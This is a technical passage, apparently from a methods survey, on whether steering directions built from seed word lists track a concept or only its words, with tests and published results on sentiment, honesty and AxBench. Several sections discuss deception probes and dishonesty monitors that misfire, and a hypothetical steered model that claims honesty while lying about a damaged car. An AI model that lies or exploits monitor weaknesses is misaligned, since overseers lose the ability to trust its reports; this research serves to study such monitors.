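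One way to check a word's sense is to list the ten or twenty rows closest to it in the same table, after centring. If the neighbours of "firm" are "company" and "employer", it is a bad seed for hardness. The list can miss a less common sense, though, because neighbours of the main sense may fill it. Neighbours can also be unreliable. Antoniak and Mimno found in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities* that small changes to the training text considerably changed the distances between neighbours in static embeddings. They recommend averaging over several embedding models, which isn't possible when the aim is to steer one particular model. It's better to look for a pattern among the neighbours than to rely on the closest one.

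The easiest way to remove accidental traits is to pair words from the two poles and match each pair in part of speech, frequency, register and era. Pairing "cheerful" with "gloomy" and "joy" with "sorrow", for example, largely cancels what the words in each pair have in common. To check whether a trait remains, researchers can build a direction for it from words unrelated to the concept, such as "purchase" and "assist" against "buy" and "help" for formality, and compute its cosine similarity with the steering direction. If the trait has nothing to do with the concept, the similarity should be close to zero. When it isn't, replacing a few seed words is usually safer than subtracting the trait direction, which will have its own errors.

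People who write a seed list have a harder time spotting their own assumptions, because those assumptions seem natural to them. Antoniak and Mimno recommend recording where the seeds came from and why each was chosen, and comparing them with alternative lists. The best alternative comes from someone who knows the concept's definition but hasn't seen the first list. If the centroids of the two lists agree much less than the formula predicts, the two people probably mean different things by the concept, and they should settle the definition before adding any words.

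## When does the direction follow words instead of the concept?

Even if every word in a seed list for honesty has one sense, a well-trained row and a matching opposite, the list's centroid comes from words that name honesty, and people rarely show honesty by naming it. A seller who says "To be honest, this car has never been in an accident" may well be lying, while one who says "I scraped the door last winter" is being honest without using any honesty words.

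A direction is a lexical proxy when it follows certain words instead of the concept the engineer wanted it to follow. This can happen even with good seed words, because naming a concept is different from showing it, so choosing better words can't fix the problem.

### Naming and showing

Naming a concept in a text is different from showing it. A dictionary entry for "honest" contains many words about honesty but isn't an act of honesty. A story about a widower who still lays two places for dinner is sad without containing the word "sad".

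Negation is harder still, since "not happy" contains "happy". Suppose we score a phrase by adding up its words' dot products with the direction, which is roughly what reading a text from its table rows amounts to. If "happy" scores 1 and "sad" scores −1, "not happy" should come out negative and "not sad" positive:

$$s_{\text{not}} + 1 < 0, \qquad s_{\text{not}} - 1 > 0$$

No direction can meet both conditions, whatever seeds it is built from, because the first requires "not" to score below −1 and the second requires it to score above 1.

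Steering at the last layer has a similar problem. After "She was not", a fixed push towards happiness makes "She was not happy" more likely.

A model's layers can resolve negation, because the hidden state at "happy" can depend on the "not" before it. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues measured this in GPT-2 Small in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023). They built a direction from the first-layer hidden states of 30 positive and 30 negative adjectives, all in the same template sentence about a film. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the hidden states at "fail" and "doubt" began on the negative side of this direction and moved to the positive side a few layers later. Over 27 examples of negation, 96% of the readings had changed sides by layer 10. A direction made from words can therefore give correct readings for negated text if the hidden states come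 from a late enough layer.

### Two separate failures

An engineer can use a direction to read a text, by taking the dot product of its hidden states with the direction, or to steer a model. A lexical proxy can go wrong in both uses:

- **Reading.** The direction gives a high score to texts that only mention the words. A monitor for dishonesty might flag a newspaper article about perjury and miss a smooth lie.
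- **Steering.** The model uses the words without the behaviour. Asked about a damaged car, a model steered towards honesty might write, "Honesty matters to me, and I can truthfully say it's in perfect condition."

A direction can recognise a concept in text but fail to steer the model's answers, or the reverse. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a critique of research on human-like misbehaviour in AI systems, cite earlier work in which the best vector for predicting a behaviour differed from the best one for steering it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) likewise reports that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it do not always go together. An engineer therefore has to test separately whether a direction recognises honest texts and how it changes the model's answers.

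### Concepts beyond their words

Sentiment has an unusually rich vocabulary, but models also represent it at tokens that aren't sentiment words, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on film reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Removing a sentiment direction from the hidden states at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it only at the commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Guessing would give 50%, so removing the direction at the commas alone eliminated 36% of the model's advantage over guessing, compared with 76% for all tokens. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

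A comma has the same embedding row in every review, so the layers must have added the sentiment at its position. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, where the model gathers a phrase's sentiment at its end and reads it from there later. Summarisation mattered more when the phrase was further from where the model used its sentiment. In short stories such as "John loves parties. ... John feels very", changing the information at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing it in the phrases before them. With 22 tokens of irrelevant text in between, the ratio was 1.15.

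They also tested how far directions learned from adjectives carried over to real reviews. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they exchanged the sentiment component between a positive and a negative text and counted how often the model's answer flipped:

| Direction | Template reviews | Real film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means over adjectives | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Direction trained to change the answer | 100% | 53.5% |
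| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

In the template reviews, the adjective and one verb carry all the sentiment, and the difference in means does well. Real reviews express sentiment in many other ways, and on these the difference in means usually fails to flip the answer. The test is demanding because the exchange takes place in only one layer, but the drop is large. The trained direction came from the same template sentences, so some of the drop comes from the averaging, not the choice of words.

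*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the way a text uses sentiment changes how the model represents that sentiment, in ways that a shared direction doesn't capture. It compares positive and negative texts about the same event.

Earlier work on static embeddings showed that removing a gender direction can leave gender information behind. Bolukbasi and colleagues had used their gender direction to reduce stereotypes, by removing it from every word that isn't gendered by definition. "Nurse" was then no closer to "she" than to "he". In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each gender and clustered them into two groups by their new vectors. The groups matched the original leanings for 92.5% of words, compared with 99.9% before the removal.

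A classifier trained on 1,000 such words also recovered the original leaning of 88.9% of 4,000 others. "Nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because removing one direction had barely changed the distances between words. A second method, which trains the vectors to keep gender in a single coordinate, did no better overall. Its clusters matched the original leaning for 85.6% of words, and the classifier was right for 96.5%.

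Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it. Their classifier could learn curved boundaries, so the remaining information needn't lie along another single direction that an engineer could also remove. In steering, removing a seed-word direction from a model's hidden states can reduce the score on that direction to zero but leave much of the concept in place.

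### Vectors from stories

If seed words name a concept, the obvious alternative is to collect texts that show it. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, did this for 1,036 contrasts, such as admitting an error against hiding one:

1. The researchers, with help from language models, write one or two sentences that define the contrast.
2. A language model invents a situation and tells it as two stories, one for each side, with the same characters and setting.
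3. Two models repeat this in five languages and ten genres, which gives 1,000 stories per side.
4. The model to be steered reads the stories. For each story, the researchers average the hidden states over all tokens after the first 50.
5. The vector is the difference in means between the two sides.

The two million stories cost about $500, or $0.48 per contrast. That weakens the cost argument for word lists, although the steered model still has to process the stories. Fewer stories would often be enough. Two vectors built from separate sets of 128 stories per side had a typical cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93, but with eight stories per side it was only 0.39 to 0.47.

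For at least half of the contrasts, no story names the side it illustrates. The steered answers also often show a concept without naming it. When a user asked Qwen3-8B why it was better than similar systems, steering towards overclaiming made the model call itself "the ultimate genius". An engineer writing a seed list for overclaiming would be more likely to include "exaggerate" and "boast" than "ultimate" or "genius".

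The two sides still differ in vocabulary. "Sorry" appears in 39 of 200 English stories about admitting an error and in none about hiding one. Scherbakov and colleagues measured such differences with a classifier given only the words and two-word phrases in each story. Its median AUC was 98.6%, and 98.4% after they removed 107 common function words. The vectors could therefore still represent words rather than the concept, with "sorry" in place of "honest".

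To test this, the researchers took the English stories for ten contrasts, replaced every occurrence of the 30 words most typical of each side with a neutral noun such as "thing" or "place", and recomputed the vectors in Qwen3-8B. Eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The other two were "universalism", at 0.91, and "utilitarian push", at 0.78. Replacing 60 other words instead left every similarity at 0.98 or above.

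Sixty words is long for a seed list, so the result suggests that most of these directions depend little on any list of that size. Scherbakov and colleagues interpret it as evidence that the vectors capture the concept and not just its characteristic vocabulary. The test is weaker evidence for that claim, because many less typical words remained in the stories, and a model can often guess a masked word from the rest of the sentence. Keyword-free test sets check this more directly.

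A second analysis, of single tokens, found that near the first layer of Qwen3-8B, a token's position along a concept vector correlated at 0.36 with how typical its own word was of either side. By the output, that correlation had fallen to 0.075. At layer 22, the position correlated at 0.44 with the words that came before. From layer 7 onwards, the concept was easiest to read at punctuation, then at function words, and hardest at content words, which fits the finding about commas. In the embedding layer, which a table lookup draws on, the order was reversed.

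The vectors also match different words in different models. For the same concept, the top 20 words in each model's output table overlapped by an average of only 2.8% between models. Word fragments and foreign words account for some of the mismatch, but the overlap among English content words was still only 5.5%. By contrast, the relations between the concepts were nearly the same in all three models.

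### More words without a better score

Scherbakov and colleagues also checked whether steering makes a model use a concept's words. For each of 20 contrasts, they picked the 20 words most strongly associated with the concept's stories rather than its opposite's, leaving out common function words, and counted them in Qwen3-8B's answers. Steering strength is measured as a fraction of the typical length of a hidden state. The steering score, from 0 to 2, combines a judge's ratings for expressing the concept, staying on the subject and writing fluently.

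| Strength | Share of concept-associated words | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.87% | – |
| 0.1 | 2.26% | 1.19 |
| 0.25 | 2.83% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 3.99% | 1.35 |

Increasing the strength from 0.1 to 0.25 raised the share of concept words by 0.57 percentage points and the score by 0.14. Increasing it again to 0.5 raised the share by another 1.16 points but the score by only 0.02. At that strength, the share had risen for all 20 contrasts and was more than double the unsteered share on average.

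Contrasts with a larger rise in concept words tended to have somewhat higher steering scores, but the rank correlation was 0.36, which could easily be chance with only 20 contrasts. An engineer who judged steering by counting the concept's words would therefore learn little about which directions work, and would probably set the strength too high.

The extra words may still have expressed the concept. In the paper's main steering experiment, the rating for expressing the concept kept rising with strength while relevance and fluency fell, so a combined score can stay flat even as the concept gets stronger. Repetition may also have inflated the word count. At a strength of 0.5 in the model's best layer, 16.6% of the answers steered towards a concept were highly repetitive.

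In a separate test with far stronger steering, only one of 20 contrasts, "uses first-person", still received any credit for its concept at the two higher strengths. Its answers had collapsed into repeating the word "I".

All these vectors came from stories. A direction built from the words themselves would probably raise those words' share more for the same change in behaviour, but this is an inference from the arithmetic at the last layer.

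### Contrast pairs learn words too

A defender of word lists can argue that using texts instead doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier can tell honest stories from dishonest ones by their vocabulary alone, a difference in means over those stories may reflect much of that vocabulary. The defender can add that a seed list has the advantage of letting the engineer see what went into it.

The evidence for this reply is strong where intent matters. Gupta and colleagues tested two published deception probes, which are classifiers trained on Llama-3.3-70B's hidden states from contrasting honest and deceptive texts. They wrote new prompts in which the model says false things without trying to fool anyone. In one, an actor rehearses a student's made-up excuse, "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week," repeating the student's words without lying.

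Both probes labelled 87 to 100% of the harmless texts as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing "wrong answers only" or reciting a line. The false alarm rate was below 36% when the model paraphrased or translated a deceptive line. When it played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the rate was 96% for one probe and 4% for the other. The training texts made a large difference, but neither set produced a probe that detected intent.

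But an engineer can repair a set of texts by adding examples that a list of single words can't express, such as negated statements. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier research on directions that separate true statements from false ones. A direction learned only from affirmative statements mixed truth with whether the statement was affirmative or negated, and adding negated statements separated the two. An engineer could likewise add sarcastic remarks and actors' rehearsed lines to the honest set.

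A direction built from words may still work for an abstract concept. In the preliminary behaviour test of *AutoLexSteer*, a vector built from word associations raised Llama's honesty score from 0.39 to 1.54, compared with 1.24 for a vector built from contrast pairs of multiple-choice questions. It also affected unrelated prompts less. However, the model had to read the word lists to produce this vector, so the result doesn't show that a vector taken directly from the embedding table would work. The unwanted effects the paper describes are refusing and disagreeing, so its honesty test may largely measure whether the model contradicts the user, which is narrower than whether it lies.

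### Which concepts are most exposed?

The risk should be highest when the same words can appear on both sides of a contrast. This is partly an inference, since none of these studies compared seed-word directions across honesty, intent, sarcasm, sentiment and topics.

The best direct evidence is for honesty. In the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, vocabulary separated truthfulness from lying with an AUC of 83.4%, among the lowest 5% of all contrasts, and egoism from altruism with an AUC of 71.9%. Both are well above chance, so the words carry some information, but liars and honest people largely use the same words.

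Word lists probably capture intent even less well. The actor and the student use the same words with different intent, and only the situation distinguishes them. Sarcastic remarks can use the words of praise, as in "Great, another delay", while "sarcastic" and "ironic" mostly occur in descriptions of other people's remarks. A seed list of those two words would therefore represent descriptions of sarcasm, and a list of words that sarcastic people use would look like a list for praise.

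Topics should be the least prone to this problem, because it is hard to write at length about weddings without using wedding words, and a text that uses many of them is usually about weddings. The problem is milder for plain sentiment than for honesty, because people often express a favourable opinion with a favourable word. The sentiment lexicon's high success rates in Gemma support this, though the poor transfer from adjectives to real film reviews shows that the problem still affects sentiment.

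A direction that follows words is the right tool when the goal is to change which words the model uses. A company may want its assistant to say "guests" instead of "customers", or a teacher may want a story that uses this week's vocabulary. A judge that looks for a deeper concept would measure the wrong thing in these cases. Avoiding insults is close to this kind of goal, which would explain why fixed vocabulary shifts did nearly as well as LM-Steer on toxicity.

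## How can one test whether the direction tracks the intended concept?

A direction that tracks sadness and one that tracks sad words give similar results on ordinary text, because sad texts usually contain sad words, so a useful test has to distinguish the two. The tests below are ordered roughly by the compute and effort they need, so that researchers can reject a poor direction before they generate and judge text.

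| Test | What it needs | Result that counts against the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank words that weren't on the list | A second word list | The concept's words score no higher than their opposites |
| Repeat with matched random lists | Word frequencies | Random lists do about as well |
| Project texts that separate concept and words | About a hundred short texts | Scores follow the words |
| Change the language and format | Translated and reformatted texts | The concept no longer affects the score |
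| Steer with the seed words banned | Generated text and a judge | The concept disappears along with the words |
| Steer with other directions and with a prompt | More generated text | A random direction does as well |
| Steer on unrelated prompts | Ordinary questions and text | Answers get worse or perplexity jumps |

Comparing two halves of the seed list isn't among these tests, because both halves can agree on the wrong thing.

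### Words that weren't on the list

One can test the direction on 20 words for each end of the concept, taken from a list that someone else wrote and excluding any that share a root with a seed word. Each word's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction, and the AUC measures how well the scores separate the two ends. If the AUC is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing, the direction doesn't generalise to other words, and the remaining tests aren't worth running.

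With 20 words at each end, chance alone would keep the AUC between about 32% and 68% in 95% of cases. That range is too narrow for related words, because a direction that happens to favour "cheerful" will tend to favour "merry" too. Random word lists give a more realistic range:

1. For each seed word, draw a random word with a similar frequency, a vector of similar length and the same part of speech.
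2. Build a direction from the random words with exactly the same recipe.
3. Score the same held-out words with it.
4. Repeat this 999 times and count how many random directions match or beat the real one.

If four of them do, the p-value is $(4+1)/(999+1) = 0.005$.

Matching the random words to the seeds by frequency matters most when the two poles differ in frequency. Suppose the positive seeds are common words, the negative seeds are rare, and the real direction reaches an AUC of 85%. If directions built from matched random lists, which have the same imbalance, average 75%, frequency could explain most of the result. Directions built from unmatched lists would average about 50%, so comparing against them would not reveal the problem.

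Random words have little in common, so their centroid doesn't represent a particular topic. A stricter control uses lists of related words on a different topic, such as weather or furniture. The later tests can use these lists too.

A lexical proxy can pass all of these tests, since the test items are themselves words.

### Texts with and without the words

The next test uses four kinds of text, which combine the concept's presence or absence with the presence or absence of seed words. For sadness, with "sad" and "lonely" among the seeds, they might look like this:

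| | Seed words present | Seed words absent |
|---|---|---|
| Sad | "Sad and lonely, he laid a second place for his late wife." | "He laid a second place, as he had every night since the funeral." |
| Not sad | "He laid a second place while his sister wrote 'sad' and 'lonely' in her crossword." | "He laid a second place, because his sister was coming to dinner." |

The engineer runs the texts through the model, takes the dot product of each text's average hidden state with the direction, and averages the results within each group. Suppose this gives:

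| | Seed words present | Seed words absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| Concept absent | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Average | 1.95 | 0.25 | |

The effect of the concept is $1.15 - 1.05 = 0.1$, and the effect of the words is $1.95 - 0.25 = 1.7$, so this direction tracks the words. A direction that tracked the concept would have a large concept effect and a small word effect.

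The averages can hide the fact that a direction responds to the concept only when the seed words are present. If the top row were 2.0 and 0.2 and the bottom row 1.0 and 0.2, the average concept effect would be 0.5, but the effect in texts without the seed words would be zero. Checking the right-hand column separately would reveal this.

With $n$ texts in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ within groups, each effect has a standard error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 1, then 25 texts per group give a standard error of 0.2, which is small enough to detect a word effect of 1.7 but not a concept effect of 0.1. If the texts are close variants of one another, as above, comparing each text with its own variants reduces the noise.

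Two variations help to interpret the result:

- **Leave out the seed tokens.** The hidden state at "sad" may reflect the word while the full stop reflects the whole sentence, since models often gather sentiment at punctuation. Averaging only over the other tokens, or taking just the last one, may reveal a concept effect that the seed words had drowned out.
- **Use the embedding rows.** Before the first layer, the score depends only on which tokens the text contains. Any concept effect there comes from vocabulary, such as "funeral" in the example. An effect that appears only in later layers is better evidence that the direction reads the situation.

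If the direction fails the test, the engineer can try a difference-in-means direction computed from other texts. If that direction detects the concept, the seed list is probably the problem. If neither direction detects it, the test texts may be too subtle or the layer may be wrong.

### A ready-made set for emotions

Writing good keyword-free texts is slow, but a set for emotions already exists. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) contains 192 short stories that each evoke one of eight emotions, including rage and admiration, without naming it. Each emotion has 24 stories, spread over six kinds of situation, such as financial betrayal and medical failure. In one rage story, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form.

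Each story has a neutral counterpart with the same characters and setting and about the same length. In the neutral version of the father's story, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother's signature is on the original account. Another 48 stories evoke the emotions less intensely, and 48 more describe things like a lathe cutting brass in vivid detail but without emotion. If the lathe story scores as high as the betrayal on a direction for rage, the direction is probably responding to vivid writing.

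Keeman checked the emotional stories for emotion words using a lexicon that sorts about 14,000 English words into emotion categories. The rate of emotion words was slightly lower in the emotional stories (0.060) than in their neutral partners (0.071). A classifier trained on emotional Reddit comments gave the emotional stories a higher average probability of being emotional (0.439) than the neutral ones (0.236). But it named the right emotion for only 5.2% of the emotional stories, compared with 82.5% of texts that contained emotion words.

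A language model's hidden states contain more information than that classifier found. Keeman's earlier study used 96 of the stories with six models, and classifiers trained on the hidden states separated emotional from neutral stories perfectly. Accuracy at telling the eight emotions apart was only 1 to 7% lower than with texts that named the emotions. If a seed-word direction can't separate the pairs in a similar model, the hidden states probably contain the information and the direction misses it.

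The pairs do differ in other vocabulary. The emotional stories scored as more negative on a general sentiment lexicon because they contain words like "death", "died" and "wrong". Keeman reasonably counts these as words about the situation, not about emotion, but a seed list for grief might well include "death". An engineer should therefore first search the stories for the seed words, then repeat the test on the embedding rows.

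The set also covers only half of the two-by-two design because neither the emotional stories nor their partners name the emotion, so the engineer still has to write unemotional texts that contain the seed words. One psychologist wrote all the stories, in English and in the third person. There are 24 pairs per emotion, which is too few to detect a small effect.

### Other languages and formats

A direction for sadness should still detect sadness in a French text, a chat or a list of diary entries. To test this, the engineer translates or reformats the four groups of texts and recomputes the two effects. If the concept effect disappears in French, the direction depends on English or on the English seed words.

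A direction that fails this test can still be useful. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied seven relations between words, such as opposites, in four Llama and Qwen models. Their prompts gave examples of each relation in one of three formats: English questions, French or Spanish questions, and English multiple choice. From these prompts, they built two kinds of vector by adding up the outputs of selected attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention.

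- **Function vectors** use the heads that most help the model get the right answer.
- **Concept vectors** use the heads whose outputs are most similar for the same relation across formats.

In every model, the two selections shared at most four of their top 20 heads. Function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation.

For the steering test, the researchers mixed examples of opposites with examples of English-to-French translation, then gave the model a new word. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". Adding a vector for opposites changed the probabilities as follows:

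| Source of the vector | Largest rise with function vector | Largest rise with concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English questions | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| French questions | Start of a French word for "sweet", +31 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| English multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice prompts encoded the fact that an answer begins with a bracket. Across the study, though, function vectors usually steered more strongly than concept vectors when the format stayed the same. Concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they barely worked when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept vectors can strengthen a concept already present in the prompt but can't introduce a new one.

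An engineer who steers only English chat can accept a direction that fails in French, but a monitor that has to work on any text needs one that works in French too.

### Why reading and steering can disagree

The original results of the AxBench benchmark show a similar gap on a larger scale. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested each method on 500 concepts, both for detecting a concept in text and for steering towards it. The steering score runs from 0 to 2, and the figures are averages over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models:

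| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 94.2% | 0.239 |
| Linear probe (a trained classifier) | 94.0% | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 93.8% | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 92.9% | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 91.4% | – |

The probe detected concepts as well as the difference in means did but steered less than half as well. Sparse autoencoder features also showed that good detection does not guarantee good steering. When the researchers used labelled texts to pick the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose from 69.5% to 91.7%, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

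For example, suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is $c + n$, where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and $n$ depends on the topic and has a standard deviation of 5. The second coordinate is $n$. Later layers recover the concept by subtracting the second coordinate from the first.

| Direction | Reading | Adding it once |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | $c$, for an AUC of 100% | Raises the concept by 2 and lowers the topic by 1 |
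| (1, 0) | $c + n$, for an AUC of about 56% | Raises the concept by 1 and leaves the topic alone |

The direction (1, −1) detects the concept perfectly because it cancels the topic, but steering with it also changes the topic. Steering with (1, 0) changes the concept without changing the topic, though that direction is almost useless for detection. A classifier trained to detect the concept will learn something close to (1, −1), which may partly explain why the probe steered so poorly.

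A direction can also detect a copy of the concept that later layers ignore, in which case it works for reading the concept but not for steering. Directions built from the output table are likely to have the opposite problem. Adding a "joy" direction near the last layer can make the model write "joy", even if the hidden states of a joyful text barely align with that direction.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) found that vectors trained to predict suitable text detected concepts better than vectors trained on preferences between two responses, but that preference training produced better steering.

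A direction built from a word list could score well on AxBench's detection test by tracking the words rather than the concept. Counting words came within three points of the best method, even though the test set includes texts that use a related word in the wrong sense, such as the card game bridge when the concept is a bridge over water.

### Steering without the seed words

For steering, the most direct test is to stop the model from writing the seed words by setting the logits of their tokens to minus infinity at each step, which gives them zero probability. The ban should also cover capitalized and inflected forms, and the tokens whose rows in the output table have the highest dot products with the direction. If a word has several tokens, the ban should apply to the last one only when it follows the others, because banning a common fragment everywhere would block many other words.

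A judge then rates how strongly the text expresses the concept, working from a definition that doesn't list the seed words. The ban may change the unsteered text too, so the comparison needs both versions. If $S$ is the average rating, the share of the steering effect that survives is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{steered, ban}} - S_{\text{unsteered, ban}}}{S_{\text{steered}} - S_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

Here are some invented ratings on a scale from 0 to 2, where unsteered text scores 0.2 with or without the ban:

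| Direction | Steered | Steered with ban | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1.4 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Difference in means | 1.5 | 1.2 | 77% |

The two directions look almost equal without the ban, but the word-list direction loses most of its effect when the words are banned, which suggests that it worked mainly by inserting them.

How much of the steering effect should survive a ban on the concept's words depends on the concept. For a topic such as weddings, a ban weakens the effect of any method, so a fair test compares the direction with difference in means under the same ban. The model may also switch to close synonyms. If "joyous" becomes common after a ban on "joyful", the engineer should ban it too and rerun the test.

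Masking takes less compute because it reuses text the model has already written. The engineer replaces each seed word with a blank before the judge reads the text. However, a judge can easily guess the missing word in "I feel so ___ today", and can count the blanks to tell which text had more seed words. Deleting every sentence that contains a seed word avoids both problems, as long as enough text remains.

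### What to compare it with

Steering with a random direction of the same length shows how much any push changes the ratings. With $k$ random directions, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 0.05 requires at least 19. Directions built from matched random word lists are a stricter control than vectors of random numbers, because they also come from the embedding table and share its general properties. Another check is to reverse the sign. If both $+v$ and $-v$ make the text happier, something other than the direction's meaning is responsible.

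Difference in means shows what labelled texts would have added, but it isn't the true direction of the concept. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* that such vectors usually mix several concepts, and try to split them into separate parts. A low cosine similarity with difference in means also doesn't prove that a word-list direction is bad. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) compared seven ways of phrasing the training prompts and found that the resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

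Prompting is the comparison that matters most in practice. In AxBench, another model writes a steering prompt for each concept, and a judge rates the answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean

$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}} + \frac{1}{s_{\text{relevance}}} + \frac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

and it is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. Repeating the seed words fluently while ignoring the question therefore earns nothing.

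Prompting no longer leads the benchmark. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, studied how a prompt changes a model's hidden states and found that it changes them a lot at some tokens and hardly at all at others. They trained a steering method to imitate this, with a direction at every layer and a strength that varies from token to token. Their comparison covers layer 20 of each model:

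| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Best earlier single trained vector | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained to imitate prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In the smaller model, the gain over prompting came with a noticeable drop in relevance. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an even higher score for that model, 0.914, using LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. LoRA scored only 0.641 in the original benchmark, so training details can matter as much as the choice of method. The prompting score has been more stable. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) repeated the prompting test in the 9B model and got 1.079.

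All the methods that now beat prompting need training. A word-list direction needs none, so it is natural to compare it with difference in means, which performs far worse than a prompt of about 93 tokens in both models.

AxBench may also overstate how well word lists work. Its concepts come from descriptions of sparse autoencoder features, which, as Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge, often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the benchmark samples its test instructions instead of designing them to test specific concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders, claiming in its full title that they can outperform simple baselines. An engineer testing a particular concept will learn more by using AxBench's scoring method with instructions written for that concept.

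### Choosing the layer and strength fairly

A direction's settings can also determine whether it does better or worse in a comparison. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, examined this in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They built directions for concepts such as Paris from a few sentences each and measured how much steering raised the probability of related words.

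A common but careless procedure made larger Qwen3 models seem easier to steer. It added each direction at its natural length, used one fixed layer and strength for all models, and measured only the probability of the first target token. The same nominal strength changed the hidden state by a different relative amount in each model, because the direction's length varied between 12% and 27% of the hidden state's length, with no clear relation to model size.

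Wu, Zhao and Chen fixed this by scaling each direction to length 1 and setting the strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length. They chose the layer and this fraction using some of the concepts and tested on the others. Each concept had a partner, such as Tokyo for Paris. To pass, the Paris direction had to raise the Paris words relative to the Tokyo words, the Tokyo direction had to do the opposite, and random directions had to do neither.

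| Share of concepts that passed | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and strength | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Chosen on other concepts | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |

The two rows use different sets of concepts, so they aren't directly comparable, but the lower one is much steadier. With the better procedure, steering worked at every model size, with no significant trend. Changing any one of the careless choices removed the apparent trend. As steering strength increased, the effect rose and then fell. The best layer was about 80% of the way through every Qwen3 model tested, deeper than the two-thirds point the researchers had first picked by hand.

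An engineer who tunes a word-list direction and the alternatives separately should give each the same number of tuning attempts and test them on prompts not used for tuning. AxBench does this with ten instructions per concept. It tries 14 strengths, chooses the best on five of the instructions and reports that strength's score on the other five.

None of these controls would expose a lexical proxy. The test for Paris adds up evidence from the words "Paris", "France", "Eiffel" and "French", so a direction that only promotes those words would pass. Wu, Zhao and Chen say that their work still lacks an evaluation that doesn't rely on words. Banning the seed words provides one.

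### Unrelated prompts and perplexity

A direction for cheerfulness shouldn't change a model's accuracy on arithmetic, code or factual questions. To check this, the engineer asks such questions with the direction applied at the chosen strength and compares the accuracy with that of the unsteered model. The test should also include a few harmful requests, because Hiramatsu and colleagues cite earlier work in which steering towards happiness made a model more likely to comply with them.

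Perplexity can measure two kinds of damage:

- **The steered model reads ordinary text.** A rise in its perplexity shows that steering has made it worse at predicting normal language.
- **The unsteered model reads the steered output.** A high perplexity suggests broken text. But a loop such as "joy joy joy" is easy to predict and gets a low perplexity, so this measure needs a separate check for repetition.

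Some rise in perplexity is unavoidable if steering works, since cheerful answers to dull questions are unusual text. It's therefore best to compare directions at settings where they express the concept equally strongly. If the word-list direction raises perplexity twice as much as another direction at those settings, that counts against it.

The steering settings should stay the same across all tests. A strength that suits one task may ruin another, and retuning for each task would hide this. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) keeps the settings fixed while testing whether steering controls the concept, whether the model keeps its other abilities, and whether the steering is robust under stress.

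### Predicting unreliable steering

An average score can hide prompts on which steering does nothing or has the opposite effect. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) steered three small models towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, at many strengths. A judge sorted the 1.4 million outputs into too weak, successful and too strong. Over all strengths, steering with difference in means succeeded in 16 to 22% of cases. The range of strengths that worked varied greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. An engineer should therefore report the average along with the share of prompts on which the direction helped, did nothing or did harm.

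Some warning signs are visible before any steering. Braun looked for them in Llama 2 7B, using difference-in-means vectors and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired hidden states pointed in similar directions, and when the direction separated the positive examples well from the negative ones. A standard measure of separation is

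$$d' = \frac{m_+ - m_-}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

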